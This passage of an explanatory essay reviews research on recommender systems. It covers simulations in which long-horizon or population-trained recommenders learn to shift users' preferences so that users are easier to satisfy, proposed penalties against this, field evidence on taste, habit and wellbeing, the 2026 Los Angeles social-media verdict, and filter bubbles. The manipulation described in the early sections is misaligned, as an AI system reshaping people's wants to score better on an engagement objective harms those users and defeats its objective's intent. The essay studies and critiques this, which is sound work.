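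Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune machine learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to their settings. Each learner was still myopic, but with large populations many learned to cooperate. The selection step kept the learners that were doing well, which tended to be those that had improved their own circumstances.

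Even without the selection step, a myopic Q-learner mostly cooperated in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate right after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and it attributed those higher rewards to cooperating.

They also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article always makes a user more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training.

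Users in this simulation drift by design, whatever the algorithm does. The experiment shows that changing the training procedure can speed up the drift even when the stated objective stays the same. This matters for real platforms because companies also select among systems. If engineers run several myopic rankers for a month and keep the one with the best retention, they are doing by hand roughly what population-based training does automatically. They could end up keeping a ranker that happened to make its users easier to please, without anyone noticing why it did better.

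### How retraining can shift users without any planning

Platforms retrain their models on new data that earlier models influenced. This feedback loop is enough to shift users even if nothing in the system plans ahead or selects for long-term results.

In the click example, the myopic system shows only balanced items forever. Suppose a marketing campaign forces three extreme items into the feed. The user's chance of clicking another extreme item is then 0.6, above the 0.5 for a balanced item. Once the retrained model reflects her new behaviour, it ranks extreme items first, and each one raises her interest further until her chance of clicking them reaches 0.9. Random exploration, which many systems use to gather data, could have the same effect. If one round in twenty shows a random extreme item, three will appear in about 60 rounds.

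*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which draws on a field experiment, describes how a temporary boost to a category can have lasting effects. A system that underestimates a user's interest in a category rarely shows it to her, so she has few chances to correct the estimate. A campaign that promotes the category gives her those chances, and her responses affect what she sees after the campaign ends. The effect should be larger for users whose tastes the system had misjudged, and it should persist only if the system's next update uses their responses.

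The user in that account may not have changed. She may always have liked the category, and the system only found out because of the campaign. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that repeated retraining makes it hard to tell whether the system has learned about its users or the users have changed.

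Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, proved that even the simplest recommender can reshape tastes if people drift toward what they like. They represent a user's preferences as a vector $p_t$ of length 1 and each item as another such vector $q$. Her affinity for the item is the inner product $p_t^\top q$, which is 1 for a perfect match and negative for something she dislikes. After she consumes an item, her preferences become

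$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q,$$

rescaled to length 1, where $\eta$ sets how easily she changes. She moves toward items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

Suppose a system repeatedly shows a user the same item, her initial affinity for it is 0.5, and $\eta = 0.1$. Her affinity rises to about 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. A system that maximizes ratings in this model can therefore pick almost anything she mildly likes and repeat it. When the catalogue has fewer items than the platform has users, people with different tastes converge on the nearest item and the variety among them disappears, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

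### The simulated users

All of these results depend on rules that the researchers wrote for how people change, and the rules contradict each other. A left-wing user who is shown a right-wing article becomes more interested in right-wing articles in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, but more interested in left-wing articles in the one by Kasirzadeh and Evans. A policy that successfully manipulates people in one simulation would fail in the other. The rules could also include boredom, since people tire of content that is too similar. If each extreme item in the click example lowered the chance of a click on the next one, a planner would gain nothing by showing any.

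The speed of change matters as much as its direction. An increase of 0.1 per item is very large. If each extreme item added only 0.01, the extreme strategy would come out ahead from a horizon of 42 rounds instead of six, and at 0.001 it would take 402. Heavy users of short-video apps may see about 400 items in a day or two, so the greater obstacle is detecting a change of a tenth of a percentage point per item amid everything else that affects whether someone clicks. Krueger and colleagues note that a system may fail to pursue an incentive simply because the learning problem is too hard. The simulated systems faced an easier problem. The one built by Carroll and colleagues chose among six mixes of content, while a real platform chooses among millions of items.

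The simulated users are also passive. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that the feed influences them and consume less of what it recommends. In the model, these users could prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions and still get some value from the platform. A companion paper, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically, and psychology research suggesting that opinions tend to return to a baseline after a temporary change. The model of reactive users is also theoretical, so it mostly shows how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about how users behave.

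Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will have that property. Their simulations are good evidence that ordinary algorithms can learn to increase engagement by changing people's preferences when there is an easy way to do so, but almost no evidence about how often there is one.

### How far ahead deployed systems look

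Platforms use long-horizon learning, though less than the word "reinforcement" in their papers might suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews a live video recommender that used RL techniques to correct for being trained on data from earlier versions of itself. One of the changes increased watch time by 0.85%. According to the survey, the original paper did not separately measure the effect of accounting for how recommendations change users, so the gain may have come from showing a wider range of videos.

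*RecoMind* (2025) more directly compared an RL policy with a greedy one-step policy, in a test on 40 million users of a video streaming platform. The RL policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. It looked ahead only within a session. That would be long enough in the click example, but most people's tastes probably don't change much in half an hour. Better pacing or more variety could also explain the gain.

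Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has tried optimizing over a much longer time horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that learns the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on 20% of users of Kuaishou's short-video feed in late 2024, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. These effects are small for any one person, but the company considers such a gain in retention highly significant at its scale.

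Pinterest, the image-sharing service, mostly avoids RL. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) says that, to the team's knowledge, no RL approach explicitly targets long-term return visits while solving the attribution problem at Pinterest's scale. The system it describes instead ranks items partly by how likely a user is to save them and come back to them.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (July 2026), described a broader version that Pinterest has deployed in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. They say that RL remains difficult in production because it needs a lot of data, must choose among an enormous number of actions, and depends on rewards that may not carry over from one part of the product to another. So they looked for early behaviour that predicts whether people will keep coming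 back.

Wang and colleagues studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict who would make this change and used it to find promising signals. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth predicted the change, while skimming many items was often a misleading signal. The ranking system now gives a recommendation credit for what the user does later in the session, such as saving or downloading other items, with less credit for more distant actions. The researchers call a trail from one item to related ones a "rabbit hole", which here means a long browse and is unrelated to extremism.

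This system gives credit for later behaviour without using RL, so a system described as "supervised" is not necessarily myopic. The signals it rewards were chosen because they predict that a user will go from opening the app about once a week to opening it every other day. The company wants this change in habit, but nothing in the paper suggests that the system changes what people like.

No published study appears to have found a deployed recommender changing its users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. The platforms' own tests can't be used to tell, because they measure clicks, watch time and retention, which would rise whether a system served people's tastes better or changed them.

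A company could run a better test by randomly assigning users to a long-horizon or a myopic system for several months, then showing both groups the same random selection of items and comparing what they choose. If the long-horizon group had moved toward whatever gets the most engagement and the other group hadn't, that would be fairly strong evidence that the long-horizon system had changed its users. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they don't control the ranking.

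### Proposed safeguards

Some proposals try to remove the incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested "context swapping", which rotates learners among separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that changes its users soon loses them to another learner. This worked well in their simple tests but not in the news simulation. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a system for the engagement predicted by a model of the user's preferences, rather than her actual engagement, so that the system would gain nothing by changing her. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change on their own. If someone becomes interested in politics because of an election, a system that relies on an old model of her would keep withholding political news.

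Carroll and colleagues leave the incentive in place and penalize the result. They define some changes as "safe shifts" and measure how far a policy $\pi$ takes users away from them:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the user chose, $u_t^{\pi}$ is her preferences under the policy, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what her preferences would have been after a safe shift. If she values the items much more than she would have with the safe preferences, the system has probably changed her. The researchers tried two versions of the safe preferences. One keeps her starting preferences, and the other lets them develop under random recommendations, which the researchers call natural preference shifts. They then trained a system to maximize the sum of ordinary engagement and the value of the same items under each version of the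 safe preferences.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Users of the long-horizon system without the penalty ended up with items that were worthless by their starting preferences. The penalty fixed this. The penalized system unsurprisingly has the highest sum, since the researchers trained it on that sum. With the penalty, engagement was about 30% lower (5.28 instead of 7.49). The researchers call this drop slight, but a company would notice it.

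These figures come from a system trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would first have to learn a model of its users from past data. When the researchers did that, the penalty still worked. The learned model ranked the penalized and unpenalized systems correctly, but it greatly underestimated the harm, giving the unpenalized system a score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36.

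The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose the planner in the click example also counts each item's value under the user's starting preferences, with the same weight as clicks. Over ten rounds, balanced items score 5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0 and extreme items score 6.9 + 3.0 = 9.9, so the planner now chooses balanced items. Over eleven rounds, the scores are 11.0 and 11.1, so it chooses extreme items again. Once the user has fully changed, each extreme item gains 0.4 clicks and loses only 0.2 in starting value, so the penalty needs at least twice the weight of clicks to keep the planner on balanced items over any number of rounds.

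Dean and Morgenstern propose making stable preferences the goal. They show that a system can do this by choosing randomly among several items that surround the user's taste, so that their pulls cancel out. If it always recommended the closest item, her taste would drift toward that item. They prove that their method keeps her preferences approximately where they started if the catalogue is varied enough, she becomes less malleable over time, and the system can work out her initial tastes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) has a looser version called bounded influence, which limits how far and how fast a system may move someone compared with a baseline policy. In the click example, a cap that kept her chance of clicking extreme items at or below 0.5 would leave the planner nothing to gain.

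Each of these proposals needs a baseline, and there isn't an obviously right one. Keeping people's starting preferences would mean preventing even ordinary changes, such as a 15-year-old's taste in music developing. A random feed isn't especially natural either, because it depends on what people happen to upload. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes.

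Ashton and Franklin argue that no causal analysis can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that this requires knowing what the user thinks of the change. They call this the user's meta-preference, a preference about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so he would welcome a recommender that gave him a taste for them. People also care about how they change, and may welcome a taste they set out to acquire but resent the same taste if someone else instilled it. A system that could predict its effects might ask for consent beforehand, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

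This seems to me the right question, and it is the only proposal here that could distinguish opera from extremism in the click example. It is also the hardest to carry out, because nobody can yet predict how a particular video will change a particular person, and few people would want to answer a question before each one. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge the deeper problem that a system could change the meta-preferences themselves. They think these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

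## What has been measured of changes in taste and habit

Researchers haven't observed a deployed recommender making its users easier to satisfy, but they have measured closely related outcomes: how people rate what they watch, what they choose, how varied their listening is, how long they stay and how they feel. A change in any of these could reflect a change in taste, but it could also mean that a recommendation gave people useful information or saved them searching. Few of the studies can fully separate these explanations.

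### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many services show a predicted rating next to an item. Gediminas Adomavicius, who studies information systems at the University of Minnesota, and his colleagues tested whether the prediction changes how much people say they like the item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) describes three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants saw a predicted rating, watched a television programme and rated it straight afterwards. In the third, they rated jokes. The researchers had made some predictions falsely high or low, and participants' own ratings moved toward the predictions, with larger distortions moving them further. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so having a number in mind doesn't fully explain it.

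Psychologists call this anchoring. It is clear evidence that a recommender can change what people report, because the researchers chose the false predicted ratings and everyone watched the same programme. It is less clear whether people enjoyed the programme more, since someone unsure whether an episode deserves three stars or four may take the prediction as a hint. To find a change in taste, the researchers would have had to check weeks later whether people chose to watch more of the same show.

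The effect still matters for the feedback loop, because platforms train on ratings. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but sees a prediction of 4.5 and rates it 3.5. The system records an error of 1 star instead of 1.5, so it looks more accurate than it is, and the next model learns from a rating that the last one influenced. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later tested whether displaying predictions differently would reduce the problem (*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, 2019).

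### Recommendations as information

Outside the laboratory, recommendations clearly affect what people choose. The simplest reason is that people can't choose a film they have never heard of. A recommendation also suggests that the film is good, or at least that this person will like it.

*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment that tried to separate the two on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. The team randomly varied which films the site recommended and asked users how good they expected a film to be before they had seen it. The recommendations changed these expectations, which wouldn't have happened if they only reminded people that a film exists. According to the summary in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024), the expectations then predicted what people watched.

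This is a change in belief. A user who expects to enjoy a film more because the site recommended it has learned something about the film, or been misled about it, but her taste may not have changed. MovieLens is also an easy case, since it doesn't show films or sell advertising and gains little from keeping people on the site.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Netflix's recommender across 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the version from the start of the test, and the other got every improvement Netflix released during it. The improvements raised total viewing and the share of viewing that began with a recommendation. They also shifted viewing away from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones. All the researchers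 worked for Netflix.

They explain the result with a model in which nobody's taste changes. A viewer's value for title $j$ is $U_j$, and the title she actually picks is the one with the highest

$$V_j = U_j + b \cdot \mathbb{1}\{j \text{ is recommended}\},$$

provided it beats the value of doing something else, which is 0. The bonus $b$ stands for the trouble that a recommendation saves her. Suppose that $b = 0.3$, that a blockbuster is worth −0.5 to her, and that a mid-sized thriller is worth −0.1. If the recommender doesn't know her well, it falls back on the blockbuster. That scores −0.2, the thriller still scores −0.1, and she watches nothing. A better recommender picks the thriller, which now scores 0.2, and she watches it. Netflix gains a viewing, and her preferences are the same in both cases.

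The model fits the direction of the results, but a model with changing tastes might fit them too, and sixty days is a short time to look for such a change. Aridor and colleagues take the rise in viewing as a sign that the new recommendations suit people better, an inference that can fail under the chips-and-salad model. In their own model, the average match may not improve, since better recommendations also draw people into things they only barely want to watch. Both groups had a mature recommender, so the experiment can't show what two decades of personalized recommendations have done to people's taste in films.

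### Narrower listening

Music is a better place to look for changes in taste, because people listen to a lot of it, often replay the same songs, and sometimes listen without any recommendation. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) measured how similar the songs each person listened to were to one another. Listening that came from recommendations was associated with lower diversity. People whose listening became more diverse over time relied less on recommendations and found more music themselves.

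That could mean that Spotify's recommendations narrow people's taste, or that people in an adventurous mood search for music themselves while people who want more of the same let the algorithm play. Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment, in which recommendations worked better on users whose listening was less diverse. This gives some support to the second explanation, because if recommendations suit narrow listeners best, narrow listeners will probably use them most.

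Spotify also ran a randomized experiment with podcasts, which avoids this problem. Some users got podcast recommendations personalized from their music listening, and the others got the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Personalization increased podcast streams by about 29%. It made individual users' podcast listening about 12% less diverse, but diversity across all users rose by about 6% because people's listening differed more from one another's.

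The comparison group also had recommendations, so the experiment shows only the effect of personalizing them. There were some signs that the effect spread to podcasts people found in other parts of the app. This is closer to evidence about taste than anything in the Netflix experiment, since the recommender had not shown them those podcasts. But someone who has started a true-crime series will look up the next episode herself, even if her general taste in podcasts hasn't changed.

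The direction of the effect also varies. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared algorithmic recommendations with playlists made by human editors. The two could push the diversity of someone's listening in opposite directions, and which way depended strongly on the type of user. The study also compared people's listening with popular French radio stations, which repeated songs more than listeners did by themselves but often played more songs by less popular artists. Before streaming, many people got their music from radio, which was at least as repetitive as a recommender.

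### A campaign that backfired

The podcast and Netflix experiments measured effects only while people were getting different recommendations. A lasting change in taste should persist after the treatment ends, and one recent experiment on a large short-video platform found effects that did.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports on a platform's attempt to get people to sleep more. For a random group of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

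According to the researchers, many users already liked celebrity videos, and the recommender learned this from the campaign's clicks without any change in the users' tastes.

The evidence fits that account, but it can't rule out the other one. After the campaign, the two groups had different feeds, because the recommender had learned different things about them. If the treated users kept watching more celebrity videos, the recommender may simply have kept offering them more. A week of celebrity videos may also have given some of them a new interest, or staying up may have become a habit. Because the platform adapts to its users, their continued viewing is weak evidence of a lasting change in the users themselves. Showing both groups the same videos afterwards would have helped to distinguish the recommender's effect from a change in the users.

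Watch time is much easier to change than people's interests. *WatchLens* (2026), which introduces a tool for running such experiments, includes a case study with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. It compared two groups, balanced by how much short video they normally watched, and varied only how the system chose videos on the watch page, where one video leads to the next. When the system chose similar videos, people stayed longer on every measure, and total watch time changed the most. Anything that removes a reason to close the app adds watch time, even if nobody's interests have changed.

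### How much use is habit

A habit may or may not reflect a change in taste. Someone who opens an app forty times a day may have come to want it more, or may do it without thinking. Economists usually define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today increases later use, and a self-control problem, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

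Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured both in 2020 for *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsing. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these six.

To measure habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use, for three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less.

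To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Although using it was optional and brought no reward, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits until the end of the study. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which would make no sense if they were already spending their time as they wished.

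Allcott and colleagues then asked how much people would use the apps in the long run if they had no self-control problems. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, and the researchers treat this as the direct effect of removing temptation. But using the apps less also weakens the habit, which reduces use further. From the way the effect of the payments faded, they estimated that each extra minute of daily use over three weeks directly adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and so on, shrinking by the same factor of about 0.3 each time. These add up to roughly 0.49 minutes. If $x$ is the total long-run reduction, then

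$$x = 24.3 + 0.49x, \qquad x = \frac{24.3}{1 - 0.49} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day},$$

which is 31% of 153 minutes. This is the source of the widely quoted claim that self-control problems cause almost a third of social media use.

Half of that figure comes from the habit multiplier, which the experiment supports less well than the rest. The model predicts that the effect of the limits would grow over the weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments, or that people gradually lost interest in limiting themselves. Without the multiplier, the figure is about 16%. But the calculation assumes that the limits removed all temptation, which they probably didn't, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried give more than 31%. A fair estimate for these participants seems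 to be between a sixth and a third, with a real chance that the true figure is higher.

The participants weren't typical Americans, and they spent the study in the first months of the pandemic. The surveys also guided them through setting their limits, so a tool that users had to find in a settings menu would do much less. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song add in *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, that short video has grown enormously since. Participants also differed widely from the average. By their estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

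These results don't isolate the recommender's effect, because the experiment didn't vary the ranking, autoplay or endless scroll. The six apps include web browsers, and a person may check Instagram too often because of her friends, notifications or boredom. The experiment measures how much of their use people would rather do without, and the recommender's part in that could be large or small.

The lasting effect of paying people to cut back isn't quite a change in taste. In Allcott and colleagues' model, past use makes present use more attractive, so preferences do change in a formal sense. But they point out that the persistence could also come from learning, or from ties with friends that weaken when people neglect them. Participants predicted the lasting effect accurately, but hardly cut back in the weeks before the payments began, when weakening the habit early would have made the money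 easier to earn.

### Leaving altogether, and mood

Two other experiments paid people to deactivate their accounts. In the first, which Allcott and Gentzkow ran with two other economists, four weeks without Facebook raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, according to the 2026 brief. In the second, an extra five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations. The first effect would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 54th, and the second to the 52nd. Several weeks after they were free to return, people in the first experiment were spending roughly a fifth less time on Facebook than the comparison group.

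People who were paid to cut their use in the 2020 study gained 0.09 SD in well-being, about as much as those who left Facebook. The improvement came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to tell from chance. Allcott and colleagues note that 0.09 SD is still 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy.

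The overuse also looks modest in money terms. They estimate the strength of temptation at $1.09 an hour, which implies a loss of about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year for the country. Estimates of the benefit to American users of a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. So people can use a service more than they would like and still be much better off with it than without it. These sums leave out effects on other people, though. The brief cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues, who found that the benefit turned negative once they counted the cost to non-users.

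*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports Facebook's best-known experiment on its own users, which tested whether changes to the feed affected their mood. For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some of the friends' posts that contained positive words out of one group's feeds, and some of those that contained negative words out of another's. The study covered 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative words. The other group used fewer negative words and more positive ones.

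The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect that small takes about 39,000 people per group, so hardly anyone but a platform could have found it. The effect was also on what people wrote, which may not reflect how they felt. Someone whose feed is full of good news may write more cheerfully without feeling any happier, and someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a joke.

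The users didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers argued that everyone had agreed to Facebook's data use policy on joining, and Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its ethics board need not review the study because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. Many people were outraged. The journal, PNAS, later published an expression of concern, saying that the data collection might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. The study's finding about emotion hardly justifies the alarm that followed, but the alarm about consent was better founded, because Facebook was deliberately trying to alter people's moods without telling them and couldn't have known beforehand how small the effect would be.

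### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube, a stronger conclusion than any of these experiments reached. Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old, had sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in 2023. She said that using their services from childhood had led to depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that her lawyers argued that infinite scrolling, autoplay and beauty filters hook young users.

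Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. Recommendations and notifications were among the features they blamed. The companies repeatedly objected that the case was really about content. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had told the jurors not to base their decision on content, and Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* reports that she later wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm independent of content.

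The jury found that negligence by both companies was a "substantial factor" in harming her, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube. Half of the $6 million award was punitive damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is complex and that nobody can link it to a single app.

A verdict like this isn't a causal estimate, even if it is correct. The jury had one plaintiff and no comparison group, so it couldn't observe how Kaley would have fared with a different feed or without Instagram. It had to weigh both sides' testimony and decide what was more likely than not. Under California law, a substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The 70/30 split divides responsibility between the two defendants and doesn't mean that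 Instagram caused 70% of her depression.

The small average effects in the experiments don't refute Kaley's claim either. If a platform seriously harmed one user in fifty, lowering their wellbeing by a full standard deviation, and didn't affect anyone else, the average effect would be 0.02 SD, which a study of a few thousand people would almost certainly miss. The experiments with payments and limits also lasted weeks and enrolled adults, whereas Kaley started as a child and continued for years. Allcott and colleagues think that young people may be more prone to habit formation, but their data include nobody under 18. They also distinguish features that people enjoy and would choose again from features that people use in the moment but would rather not have. Courts will need this distinction, but research hasn't settled it. Both kinds of feature increase time spent, so a company's usage figures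 can't separate them.

The judge refused the companies a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube did the same within days, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported. In August, Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory for up to $18 billion, part of it conditional on the states reaching similar terms with other companies. Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, restrictions at night, fewer notifications during school hours and an optional feed without an algorithm for teenagers, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. The default limit is close to what Allcott and colleagues recommend, though their evidence comes from adults who set their own limits with help.

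No second jury has reached a verdict in Los Angeles. Two more teenagers, known as S.J. and K.D.B., were due to go to trial there in the autumn. They had settled with TikTok and YouTube beforehand, and Meta settled with K.D.B. after jury selection began (*Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, The Korea Times, 2026). Snap then settled with both (Novak Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, Reuters, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March.

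School districts have had mixed results in their suits over social media. The first district the court chose for trial settled with all the companies, but in November a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four others (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). The same month, Google, Meta and TikTok sued to block a California law that, from 1 January 2027, would bar platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay or a personalized feed of users' posts.

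### Time more than taste

The largest effects in this research are on time and attention. A modest payment cut people's use of six apps by 39%, and a tool that helped them keep their own resolutions cut it by 16%. Personalizing recommendations raised podcast listening by almost a third. The effects on taste are smaller, and the evidence for them is of a weaker kind. People rated a programme differently after seeing a false prediction, expected to like different films, and listened to a narrower range of podcasts, but researchers could explain each of these results without supposing that people's wants had changed.

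Some of that gap comes from what gets measured. Every platform logs time spent to the second, but very few researchers have looked at what people choose elsewhere a year later, where a change in taste would show. A slow drift in taste could easily have gone unnoticed in all of these studies. But the simulated users in the theoretical work changed within a few dozen items, and if real people changed that fast, a 60-day experiment on millions of subscribers would probably show it.

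Even the effects on time don't come from the ranking algorithm alone. Kuaishou's long-horizon system raised watch time by 0.131%, about a hundredth as much as people in the 2020 experiment cut their own use when given a limit they couldn't easily ignore.

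## Filter bubbles: whether personalization narrows what people see

A recommender can narrow what a person sees without changing her taste. Spotify's personalized recommendations narrowed people's podcast listening. People worry more when the narrowing concerns politics. They usually call it a filter bubble, meaning that personalization narrows what a person sees toward what that person already likes or believes.

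### What Pariser claimed

Eli Pariser, an American political activist, popularized the term "filter bubble" in 2011 with a book and a TED talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*. He described himself as a progressive who went out of his way to meet conservatives, but he noticed that they had disappeared from his Facebook feed. Facebook had hidden them because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' links. He also asked friends to google "Egypt" during the protests there. One friend's first page of results was full of the protests, and another's had nothing about them.

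Pariser complained that people don't decide what gets into their bubble and can't see what the software leaves out. In The Marginalian's 2011 interview *The Filter Bubble*, he added that what people are likely to click on is not what they need to know.

The filter bubble thesis, as most people now understand it, claims that personalization narrows what people see and that this narrowing hardens their views. Pariser mostly argued for the first claim. He warned that a "Web of one" would be bad for democracy, but he said little in the talk about opinions becoming more extreme.

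If personalization narrows people's feeds but doesn't change their opinions, the problem is only that the feeds are boring. If seeing a narrow range of content does harden people's views, but they choose that content themselves, changing the algorithm won't help much.

Pariser's anecdotes can't show whether personalization narrows what people see. Two people's search results may differ because they live in different places or use different computers, both of which he listed as signals Google used. The differences are a political bubble only if they vary with people's politics. His Facebook story is more relevant, but it concerns one man who clicked mostly on one side's links.

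### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

To measure how much a recommender system contributes to narrowing what a person sees, researchers need to know what she could have seen, what the system showed her, and what she chose. Few people outside the platform can get all three kinds of data.

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) used Facebook data that the researchers had because they worked for the company. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, over six months from July 2014. They scored each of 226,000 "hard" news stories, on topics such as politics and world affairs, by the average politics of the users who shared it. A story was cross-cutting for a liberal if conservatives tended to share it, and the reverse.

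| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of hard news from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of hard news from friends | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction by ranking in the relative chance of seeing a cross-cutting story | 8% | 5% |
| Reduction by the user's own choice in the relative chance of clicking on one | 6% | 17% |

The top two rows are shares of stories, while the bottom two compare cross-cutting stories with congenial ones, so converting the bottom two to percentage points makes the stages easier to compare. Suppose a liberal's friends share 100 stories, 24 of them cross-cutting. If ranking makes each of those 8% less likely to appear than a congenial story, the cross-cutting share of her feed falls to about 22.5%. Her friends' sharing reduces the cross-cutting share by 21 percentage points, and the ranking reduces it by another 1.5. For a conservative,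 the reductions are 5 points from friends, about 1 from ranking and about 4 from his own clicks.

Facebook (2015) reported an even smaller average effect of ranking in its summary of the research. Across both groups, 29.5% of the hard news that friends shared was cross-cutting, compared with 28.9% of what people saw and 24.9% of what they clicked on.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit people's exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do. Pariser, in a reply that Gizmodo Australia republished, called the study good science and admitted that the algorithm's effect was smaller than he would have guessed. But he thought the conclusion was overstated, since the ranking narrowed liberals' news slightly more than their own clicks did. He is right about liberals, but conservatives' clicks narrowed their news more than three times as much as the ranking did.

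*The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (Social Media Collective, 2015) argued more bluntly that the researchers had found a modest acceleration of selectivity and presented it as clearing Facebook of blame. An essay in Noema objected that the sample was a politically engaged 4% of Facebook's users, who probably differ from the rest. That matters for the size of every number in the table but less for the comparison between them, unless the ranking treats people who state their politics differently from those who don't.

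### Results shown and results clicked on Google

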